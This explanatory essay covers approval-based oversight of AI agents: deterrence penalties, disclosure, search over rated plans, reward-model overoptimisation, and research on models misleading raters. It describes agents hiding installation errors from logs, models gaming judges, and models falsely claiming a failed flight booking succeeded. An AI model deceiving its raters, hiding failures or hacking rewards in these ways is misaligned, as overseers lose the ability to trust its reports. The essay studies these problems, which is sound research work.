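Another approach makes silence less rewarding. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* describes an overseer who has some, perhaps tiny, chance of catching a forbidden action and imposes a penalty in inverse proportion to that chance. Saunders takes the principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must be larger when it is less certain.

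In the plagiarism case, the overseer picks a few books from the library at random and compares them with the agent's essay. Suppose a copied essay earns 10 if she doesn't notice, and she catches 1% of copies. With a penalty of F, the agent's expected reward for copying is

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × F

This is negative only if F is greater than 990. If she can check only one book in a million, F has to be about 10 million.

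The method also works for facts the overseer hasn't thought of. In a general version, Saunders forbids any action that some explanation would show to be worse than it first appears. Deleting a table that the tax report uses is such an action. Suppose the company has 100 scripts and the manager reads one at random after each deletion, so she has a 1% chance of opening the tax script. The agent gains only 1 by hiding the fault (3 for P instead of 2 for S), so any penalty above 97 makes S the better choice. The manager doesn't need to know in advance which script matters, as long as she recognises the fault when she sees it.

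She does need a set of possible checks that includes one capable of exposing the fault. For cases where nobody knows what to look for, Saunders considers drawing random text up to some length and treating it as a hint about how the agent is deceiving her. Almost all of it would be garbage. He warns that a few strings might persuade the overseer that a perfectly safe action is forbidden, and large penalties make such false alarms expensive. With a penalty of 990, an overseer who wrongly condemns one honest essay in 200 halves the expected reward of an honest essay worth 10:

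0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 990 = 5

If she wrongly condemns one in 100, honesty pays exactly as much as copying does, which is nothing.

The agent must also understand the scheme, as Saunders assumes it does. An agent that learns only from the rewards it receives may never encounter the penalty. If the overseer catches one copy in a million, an agent that has copied a thousand essays has a 99.9% chance of never having been punished, and so of never having learned from experience to avoid copying.

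Even an agent that understands the scheme may respond badly when it isn't sure whether an action is forbidden. Saunders imagines an agent choosing between analysing Shakespeare and analysing an obscure blog post. It hasn't read every book in the library, and so much has been written about Shakespeare that it might repeat someone by accident. It therefore chooses the blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be worth more. The agent also has a reason to prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden.

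Saunders's correction adjusts each penalty to the probability of detecting that particular action. The agent then has a reason to reduce the chance that it is doing something forbidden, rather than the chance of getting caught. But the overseer rarely knows the probability of detection. If the overseer underestimates it, the penalty is larger than necessary, so it still deters the agent but leaves some of the excess caution in place.

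### Treating silence as bad news

Economists who study disclosure found a condition under which the overseer needs to know less. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman can conceal data but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the withheld data is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

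Suppose buyers know that quality runs from 1 to 10, with each level equally common, and that every seller knows the quality of his own product. If buyers treated silence as average quality, 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would reveal his quality. Silence would then mean a quality between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would reveal theirs too. This continues until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from revealing their quality. Harbaugh and To (2005) call this the standard "unraveling" result and credit it to several economists, including Milgrom and Sanford Grossman, who published in the same year.

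The buyer doesn't need to know the quality herself, as long as she knows that the seller knows it and she can verify what he tells her. Suppose, similarly, that the manager is certain the agent has checked whether the tax report uses the table. If the report doesn't use it, the agent shows her the results of its check and she rates P at 10. If the agent proposes P and shows her nothing, she infers that the fault exists and rates P at −60. The agent therefore proposes S whenever it knows of the fault, and the company gains 9.2 on average, as much as if the manager had known everything herself.

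The argument weakens when the agent might not have checked. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, explains that buyers can't treat silence as the worst news if disclosure is costly or the seller may have no private information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and says nothing about bad ones. Buyers can't tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one, so they overvalue the product.

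The manager can still draw a weaker inference. Suppose she believes that the agent is informed with probability k, and she follows a fixed rule. She assumes that an informed agent reports good news and hides bad news, and that an uninformed agent has nothing to report. Informed agents with good news make up 0.9k of all cases, and the rest are silent. All the faulty tables, 10% of the total, are among the silent cases. After silence, the probability of a fault is therefore

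0.1 / (1 − 0.9k)

and she rates P at

10 − 70 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9k) = 10 − 7 / (1 − 0.9k)

This falls below 2, the value of S, when 1 − 0.9k is less than 7/8, so k must be greater than 0.125/0.9, or about 14%. The table shows the effect for several values of k, and the average gain if agents respond to her ratings:

| Chance the agent is informed | Chance of a fault after silence | Rating of P after silence | Plan an agent with nothing to report proposes | Average gain |
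|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 3 | P | 3 |
| 10% | 11% | 2.3 | P | 3 |
| 20% | 12% | 1.5 | S | 3.4 |
| 50% | 18% | −2.7 | S | 5.6 |
| 100% | 100% | −60 | S | 9.2 |

A fairly small suspicion is enough here because P was only slightly better than S to begin with. If S were worth −10 instead of 2, the manager would have to believe there was about a 72% chance that the agent was informed before silence was reason enough to reject P.

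The manager's rating rule is fixed and is not an equilibrium, which would require her assumption about how agents behave to match how they actually behave under her ratings. Above 14%, the two no longer match. P without a report now scores less than S, so agents that would have hidden bad news propose S instead, and so do agents that know nothing. The manager then stops receiving the proposals of P without a report that her rule assumes. The rule still helps the company, but an uninformed agent now proposes S, which gains 2, when P would have gained 3 on average.

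The rule also works only if the agent can prove good news. A thorough search of the company's scripts might provide that proof for the table. In the toy model, an honest agent can't prove that its string is random, so an overseer who punished silence would punish honest and dishonest agents alike.

The manager must also notice when something is missing. The buyer in Milgrom's model can detect when the salesman withholds data. But an agent that has read thousands of files leaves out much of what it read, and the manager can't infer anything from its silence about the tax report if she never wondered what else might use the table. She can require the agent to answer that question before every deletion, but only after someone has thought of it. In debate and critique schemes, a second model looks for what the first left out.

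Finally, people may not be suspicious enough of what they aren't told. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, much as the manager's rule assumes. But many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback. A manager who approves a deletion in the autumn and discovers the missing tax records in April gets very little such feedback.

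### The conditions and what breaks them

The action with the highest expected rating is also the most beneficial one, as far as the agent can tell, under these conditions:

- The overseer rates each action at her honest estimate of its benefit to the principal. Haste can break this condition, as can a rater's own interests or false beliefs about what the AI did.
- She can take into account everything the agent knows that bears on that benefit. A single fact that the agent came across while working out its action can break this, even if she is the more capable of the two.
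- She and the agent share a prior. A difference breaks this when the evidence leaves the matter open and their estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point.

An overseer who doesn't know everything the agent knows has two partial substitutes:

- She can treat silence as bad news if she knows that the agent is informed and can verify what it reports. This fails if the agent may well be ignorant, if good news has no proof, or if she hasn't thought of the question.
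- She can punish hidden faults more heavily the less often she finds them. This fails if none of her checks could expose the fault, if false alarms are common, or if the agent never learns to expect the penalty.

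## Why searching for approval selects plans that only look good

When the database agent chooses between two plans, it goes wrong only if the manager happens to overrate one of them. An agent that searches a thousand plans will almost certainly find several that she greatly overrates. Because it proposes the highest-rated plan, it will usually propose one of these. This happens even if she is honest and underrates plans as often as she overrates them.

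### Honest errors among a thousand plans

Suppose the true worth of the plans follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The manager's rating of a plan is its true worth plus an error. Her errors also follow a bell curve and average 0, but their standard deviation is 3, and they have nothing to do with how good the plan is. A formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the average worth of a plan with rating r:

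r × 1² / (1² + 3²) = r / 10

The highest of 1,000 such ratings averages about 10.2. The plan that gets it is worth only about 1.0, and the other 9.2 is error.

| Plans searched | Highest rating | Worth of the plan with that rating | Worth of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 4.9 |

Searching further still leads to better plans here, though the improvement is slow. The harm comes from believing the ratings. If a familiar fix for the slow order page is certain to be worth 2, the manager will turn it down for a plan she rates at 10.2, and the company will be worse off by 1 on average. If she had rated one plan picked at random, her rating would have been right on average.

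She can correct for this by dividing her ratings by 10, provided she knows how large her errors are. Approval can track benefit only if it rests on an honest estimate of benefit, which already includes this discount. The discount matters most when she understands some plans better than others. Suppose her errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 500 plans that she understands and 3 for 500 that she doesn't. The highest rating among the plans she understands is about 4.3, and that plan is worth about 2.1. The highest rating among the others is about 9.6, but that plan is worth just under 1. An agent that follows her undiscounted ratings almost always proposes a plan she doesn't understand, and gets less than half the benefit of the top-rated plan she does understand.

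### When a few errors are enormous

When rating errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that a high rating is still some evidence of a good plan. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a high rating can stop being evidence of a good plan when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as its size grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

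When a plan gets a very high rating, its worth and the rating error are probably both high if errors follow a bell curve, but if errors are heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation is one huge error on an ordinary plan. The table compares bell-curve and heavy-tailed errors with the same standard deviation, about 1.7. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example.

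| Rating | Average worth with bell-curve errors | Average worth with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

Heavy-tailed errors also make high ratings much more common. A rating above 10 occurs about once in 900 plans, compared with once in 3.5 million when errors follow a bell curve. As the search grows, the highest-rated plan therefore gets closer to being an average plan.

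In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is meant to limit such errors. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can't be relied on when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer in a billion from the starting model has a mistaken score of 1,000, and the rest average 0. A model that gives such an answer one time in a thousand raises its average score by 1, though its answers are no better on average. The distance between the two models, usually measured by *KL divergence*, is only about 0.013 because they behave alike 99.9% of the time.

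Reward models may not have errors of this kind. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but the text they found scored only modestly higher, and the starting model was extremely unlikely to write it.

Light tails guarantee a good result only if the errors are also unrelated to the plan's worth, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. In one of their examples, an overseer judges very good and very bad plans perfectly but makes bell-curve errors about middling ones. Her errors average zero at every level of worth, but in a long enough search the highest ratings all go to middling plans, because only middling plans can be rated above their worth.

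### One plan in a million

A search can also find a plan that fools the overseer completely. Suppose one plan in a million does this. A search of 1,000 plans will include such a plan about 0.1% of the time, and a search of ten million will almost always include one. The agent then proposes it because no other plan has a higher rating.

Suppose such a plan costs the company 100, and the other plans are those of the first calculation:

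| Plans searched | Worth of the chosen plan if none is deceptive | Chance of finding a deceptive plan | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.01% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 | 9.5% | −8.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.7 | 99.995% | −100 |

The average result is highest when the search covers about 1,000 plans. Beyond that, searching ten times as many plans adds about 0.2 to the value of an ordinary choice but multiplies the risk by nearly ten. The manager's ratings keep rising, so she can't tell from them when the average result starts to fall.

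These figures assume the agent finds deceptive plans by chance. An agent that understands the manager well could work out what she would miss and look first for plans that rely on it, so it wouldn't need ten million tries.

### Turner's argument against aiming at evaluations

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that an agent has a reason to fool its evaluator if it aims for a high evaluation rather than for what the evaluation is meant to measure. He called such an agent a *grader-optimiser*. Finding a plan that fools the evaluator into giving a very high rating is a success by the agent's own standard. One part of the system is then trying to trick the evaluator, and the designers have to make the evaluator good enough to resist it.

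Turner imagines a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She could make him care about doing what she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard. A boy who cares about her judgement benefits from learning what impresses her, whether or not it involves any work, while a boy who cares about working hard has no reason to fool her. In Turner's story, the second boy walks away from friends who are talking about a video game because he expects the conversation would leave him daydreaming in his maths lesson.

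This second boy also evaluates his plans, and he can misjudge them. A commenter suggested that he might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that he could make such mistakes but said that he isn't looking for them, whereas the boy who wants a good evaluation is looking for his mother's mistakes.

Turner explicitly applied the argument to approval-directed agents. Using hypothetical approval doesn't avoid the problem, because the agent can search for plans that would fool an overseer even after long thought, without tampering with anyone. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator were reasonably smarter than the agent.

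Turner made an exception for small sets of actions. If Arthur can only delete a table, archive it or leave it alone, none of those actions is likely to fool Hugh. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, Turner expects a smart agent to find seriously misleading ones. Even 200 words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 allow 10^600 combinations, so Hugh's judgement would have to be reliable across that range.

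Turner also limited the argument to what an agent wants. Developers can use ratings in training without producing a grader-optimiser, because a reward changes how a model thinks and doesn't necessarily become the model's goal. A boy whose mother praised him for studying may come to care about studying itself.

### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought Turner had identified an important risk but hadn't shown that the alternative was safer. A capable AI has to select its plans strongly, and strong selection for a slightly wrong target gives bad results whether the target is an evaluation or the agent's own values. An agent that aims for a good evaluation may trick the evaluator, and if the designers try to give the agent good values directly, it may end up with slightly different ones and pursue those just as hard.

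Shah asked why the mother wouldn't end up with a boy who values doing challenging things, and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. In his other example, an AI that is supposed to make diamonds shows its overseers a picture of diamonds during training, and they reward it because they think the diamonds are real. The AI may then learn to value pictures of diamonds. In this case the overseers' ignorance causes the problem during training, even though the finished agent isn't trying to impress them.

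Turner had also suggested that realistic agents consider only a few plans rather than all of them. Shah replied that this doesn't make an agent safe unless we know how it generated those plans. If an agent has already discarded a million ideas, the three plans it presents are still the product of a large search. Shah accepted that sticking to plans similar to those people had already tried would help for a while, but he expected people to eventually want very novel plans.

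He also argued that an evaluator needs to be robust only against errors the agent can find and exploit, and that it could examine the agent's reasoning or even its whole training history. He agreed that an evaluator who saw only finished plans would be easier to trick. Turner answered that an agent's values don't have to be perfect, just as a person can love their mother without defining love exactly, whereas a single plan with a greatly inflated rating can ruin a search for the highest-rated plan.

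Turner and Shah also agreed on some points. Turner granted that instilling good values is difficult, and that in theory some evaluators could withstand an unlimited search. Shah granted that the danger would go away if the designers succeeded in instilling good values. Shah also thought most near- to medium-term systems would probably pursue goals directly, even if developers used evaluators to train them, and Turner welcomed that prospect.

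They still disagreed about which kind of agent is harder to make safe, and they didn't settle the definition of a grader-optimiser. Turner had sketched an agent that generates changes to a plan and keeps those it expects to yield more diamonds. Shah said he had no clear concept of a grader-optimiser that would exclude this agent but include approval-directed ones.

Turner's argument applies to an agent that takes the action with the highest predicted rating, whichever definition is right, because choosing that action already involves a search for high ratings. For a model that developers train on ratings, Shah's question about how the model got its values is more pressing. The selection calculation applies to both, since it requires only that something picks the highest rating.

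### Measurements on reward models

The simplest way to pick the answer with the highest rating is *best-of-n sampling*. A model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as n grows. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human raters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to train smaller reward models. They then optimised answers against a smaller model's score and checked the gold score. At first both scores rose. Eventually the gold score fell while the smaller model's score went on rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve:

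gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which grows slowly with n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at 100 answers, for example, the gain would disappear at about 5 million. The researchers chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

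Normally distributed noise can't cause the fall, because with such noise more search always helps a little. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep favouring length after extra length stops being useful. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, and penalising distance from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early.

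The experiment doesn't capture the raters' own mistakes. If people had approved answers that only looked right, the gold score would have counted those answers as successes.

Later work has found the same pattern on tasks where a program can check the answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rises and then falls as best-of-n draws more answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n leads to reward hacking when n is large.

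Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used reinforcement learning to train two small models on mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge, a language model that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. In one run, the judge accepted 68% of the model's answers to test problems at the start and nearly all of them after 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 9%. When the reward was instead based on matching the correct answer, the same model finished with 32% of its answers correct.

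The judge in that run already accepted about 45% of wrong answers before training, so training had plenty of mistakes to select. With a judge nearly five times larger from the same family, the acceptance rate rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%. But even this judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wang found that larger judges within a family were harder to fool, but the experiment had only 12 pairings of model and judge, too few to establish whether the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the model.

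More ratings also help, but with sharply falling returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on how much a model can gain from M comparisons:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence from the starting model, σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true worth, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. If p is 1 and K is large, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow 5.4σ. Using a thousand times as many comparisons therefore raises the maximum gain by less than 40%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. As in the 2022 experiments, a large reward model was used in place of people.

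A reward model that does well on ordinary examples can still fail when a search optimises against it. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies visual rewards for robots, cites a 2025 result that low prediction error does not guarantee good behaviour after optimisation. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe reward models that reason before giving a score. These consistently beat simpler ones on validation tests, but often do worse than the simpler ones once developers train a model against them. Retraining the reward model on fresh human ratings slows the decline, although each round helps less than the one before.

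### Limiting the search

Searching less can help. In the example with deceptive plans, stopping at 1,000 plans instead of 100,000 turns an average loss of 8.3 into a gain of 0.9. But choosing where to stop requires some measure of true worth besides the ratings. For mathematics problems, developers can get that measure by checking the answers. The manager would need to know how common deceptive plans are and how much harm they do, and she may not discover a bad deletion until April.

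Shah's point about how an agent generates plans also applies here. Limiting the agent to three proposals reduces what the manager has to read, but the agent can still compare a million plans before choosing which three to submit. The limit has to cover the agent's own search, including any selection during training.

Another approach is for the agent to draw plans from an ordinary source, such as a model that imitates competent engineers, and pick at random from the 1% with the highest ratings rather than always taking the top one. No kind of plan can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the source. If deceptive plans make up one in a million of the source's plans, the agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of picking one, even if it draws ten million plans. In the first calculation, the plan chosen this way is worth about 0.84 on average, compared with 1.0 for the highest-rated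 plan of 1,000.

A related method, which favours high-scoring options without always taking the highest, has shown modest benefits in robot experiments. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes systems that generate 75 candidate movements and choose among them by score. In one test, the method raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. No single setting was best for both measures under every kind of error.

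A system can also lower the scores of answers that its scorer is least able to judge. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a method of this kind, based on pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of assigning low values to uncertain options. The manager should likewise discount plans she doesn't understand. Both approaches depend on someone knowing where the ratings are unreliable, so a deceptive plan that looks familiar gets no discount.

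All these limits also make good plans less likely to be selected. If one plan in a million is brilliant, picking at random from the top 1% selects it at most once in 10,000 tries, the same as for the deceptive plan. Only an overseer who can tell the two apart can raise the chance of selecting the brilliant plan without also raising the chance of selecting the deceptive one.

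## Training on raters who see only part of the result

A model can learn to exploit the mistakes of human raters as well as those of a reward model. Raters are easiest to fool when they see only part of what the AI did. For example, a ChatGPT user can give an answer a thumbs up without seeing the web pages the model read before writing it. Training on that rating rewards the model for how the answer looks to the user.

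### Rating what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such a rater mathematically. The AI's actions produce a series of events, and the rater sees some trace of them, such as a log file. She assigns a probability to each series of events that could have produced the trace, then rates the trace at their average value, weighted by those probabilities. When she compares two traces, the usual RLHF formula gives the probability that she prefers the first, using her ratings in place of the true values.

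Standard RLHF treats a rater's ratings as ratings of the events themselves. Enough comparisons would show which behaviour is best if she saw everything, but if she saw only traces of the events, training finds the behaviour whose traces look best to her. This happens even if she knows exactly what she wants and averages without error. Lang and colleagues expect the problems with real raters to be at least as bad.

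Compared with the best behaviour, an AI shows *deceptive inflation* if it leads the rater to overestimate its results more and earns higher ratings. It shows *overjustification* if it leads the rater to underestimate its results less but produces worse results, sacrificing performance to look good. Neither definition depends on what the AI intends. Lang and colleagues prove that an AI that maximises its ratings must show at least one of these failures if events fully determine what the rater sees and the highest-rated behaviour differs from the best one.

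### A failed installation with a clean log

In the main example, an AI agent installs drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. The rater sees only the log. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA command in a way that discards error messages. A failure then leaves nothing in the log and subtracts a further r, because the rater objects to hidden errors.

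Suppose the log confirms the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error. Lang and colleagues write p_H for the probability the rater gives to a hidden error (in their main text they call it p_hide). She values the log at

1 − p_H × (5 + r)

but a hidden failure is really worth 1 − (5 + r). Her overestimate is the difference:

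(1 − p_H) × (5 + r)

If p_H is 0.1 and r is 1, she rates the log at 0.4 when the true result is −5, an overestimate of 5.4. She correctly rates a failure that appears in the log at −4. Hiding the error therefore makes the result worse by 1 but raises the rating by 4.4, so training teaches the agent to hide errors.

The incentive to hide failures disappears only if the rater is very suspicious. A hidden failure scores higher than an open one until p_H exceeds 5/(5 + r), which is about 83% when r is 1. A rater who thinks it 60% likely that the agent hid an error still prefers the clean log to an honest error message, because the agent may have simply stopped, which is much better than failing.

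Suspicion has its own cost when stopping is the right choice. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. With r still at 1, the average values are:

| What the agent does | True value | Rating if p_H = 0.1 | Rating if p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | −3.4 | 1.5 | −2.9 |

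The agent should stop, but neither rater trains it to. The trusting rater teaches it to try CUDA and hide the failures. The suspicious rater thinks a clean log probably conceals an error, so she rates stopping at −4.4. This teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. This behavior, called overjustification, leaves the user 3.5 worse off on average.

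Whatever the value of p_H, an agent scores higher on average by hiding its failures than by stopping. If CUDA fails to install, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped, and if CUDA installs, the agent gets the credit.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only failures, so if it shows none, either NumPy installed or the agent never tried. The agent can also request a detailed log, which would confirm a success, but the rater would rather not read it. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of working, success is worth 5, failure is worth -1, and the detailed log reduces the value of a success by 1. An attempt with the default log is then worth 2 on average, and one with the detailed log is worth 1.5.

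A rater who is 90% sure that silence means success gives a rating of 4.5 to an agent that does nothing, so the agent learns to do nothing. If she is only 10% sure, she rates doing nothing 0.5, a quiet attempt −0.25 and an attempt with a detailed log 1.5, so the agent learns to produce long logs nobody wants. Lang and colleagues compare this with a PhD student who spends the weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

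If raters knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that, their ratings would be right on average. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. Training also makes it harder to achieve, because the agent's behavior changes after the raters have given their ratings.

### Working back from the rater's beliefs

Developers who know what a rater believed when she saw each log can try to work out what she values. In the NumPy example, suppose she is 90% sure that a silent log means success, and rates it 4.5 above a case in which the agent did nothing. Success must then be worth 4.5/0.9, or 5. This works because her other ratings determine the value of doing nothing, so the value of success is the only unknown.

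In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log message whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. The ratings therefore reveal only the average value the rater places on these two kinds of success. Suppose she considers them equally likely and values both at 10. She would give the same ratings if she valued a success with errors visible at 0 and a success with errors discarded at 20. A system that inferred the second set of values would discard errors whenever it could. If the installation had a 50% chance of success, it would expect a value of 8 from discarding errors and −1.5 from leaving them visible. More ratings can't correct this, because they would be the same under either set of values.

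Lang and colleagues give a general condition. Let Γ be the operation that adds up the values of individual states into the value of a whole series of events. Let B be the operation that turns those totals into the average the rater believes for each trace. The ratings leave open any change to the objective that lies in

ker B ∩ im Γ

which means that state values can produce the change (it is in the image of Γ) but the rater's averages never show it (it is in the kernel of B). If only the zero change meets both requirements, her ratings determine the true objective up to a constant. In that case, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

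Lang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rater in four versions of the two examples. Standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three of the four. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because in theory the ratings were not enough to determine the objective. In the remaining version, the agent still hid errors.

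The simulated rater's beliefs were known exactly, which is never true of a person. Beliefs differ between raters, and nobody assigns a probability to every possible state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features they care about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops feature-based belief models and proposes a way to use them in practice.

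### Tests with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. They gave small models two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a given problem.

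For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, a pilot study showed that raters relied on a few simple tests of their own, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

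The raters were 35 experienced readers, hired through a freelance site, and 10 students who knew Python. Each reader had three minutes and could consult the passage, while each student had ten minutes and could run the program. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Correct judgements earned them more money.

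| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the same questions became harder to judge. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

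The raters worked just as hard after the models were trained. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). After training, the reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and supported them with invented statistics or selective quotations. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, which led the students to test it more and read it less. Its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, they accepted a program that passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the version written before training had passed 58.3% but failed the first test a student tried.

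When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct, it became more accurate and misled raters far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the reward, rather than the training method, had caused the model to mislead raters.

### A model that could not have known the answer

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a simpler explanation for the reading results. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens. In their check, GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. They scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, so they could reward it for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was right.

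The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. They replied that those judges had other information to rely on, and that the published paper didn't mention the restriction.

The researchers then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason in writing before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the other changes but without the story, accuracy stayed near 50%, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. It doesn't explain every difference from the earlier experiment, because even without the story, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

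Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three conditions and had no human raters. They didn't repeat the programming experiment, although they found that its code had also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions. The original raters had the full passage and approved more wrong answers after the model's training, so the finding that people can be misled this way stands. The evidence that ordinary RLHF produces models that mislead people is much weaker, because a developer would normally let the model read the text it has to answer questions about.

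*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related change in how models write. RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to over 80%, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. In the Marketplace benchmark, one of the paper's three test sets, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression).

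### Users who reward the wrong answer

Developers can also train on feedback from the people who use a model. This costs less than hiring raters, but users reveal things about themselves in conversation, and the model can adapt to what they reveal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users reward harmful answers. Other language models simulated the users and gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this feedback over several rounds, starting from about 128,000 opening situations.

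One setting closely resembles the CUDA example. In it, a user might ask the model to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see. Users tended to react badly when the model reported the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, acted as if it hadn't tried to book, or asked whether the user really wanted to travel given the weather.

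In other settings, users could read the whole answer and rewarded it anyway. The model learned to encourage drug use or theft when users wanted encouragement, and to agree with users' political opinions however extreme they were. The original model had behaved well in nearly all of these cases, but it began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

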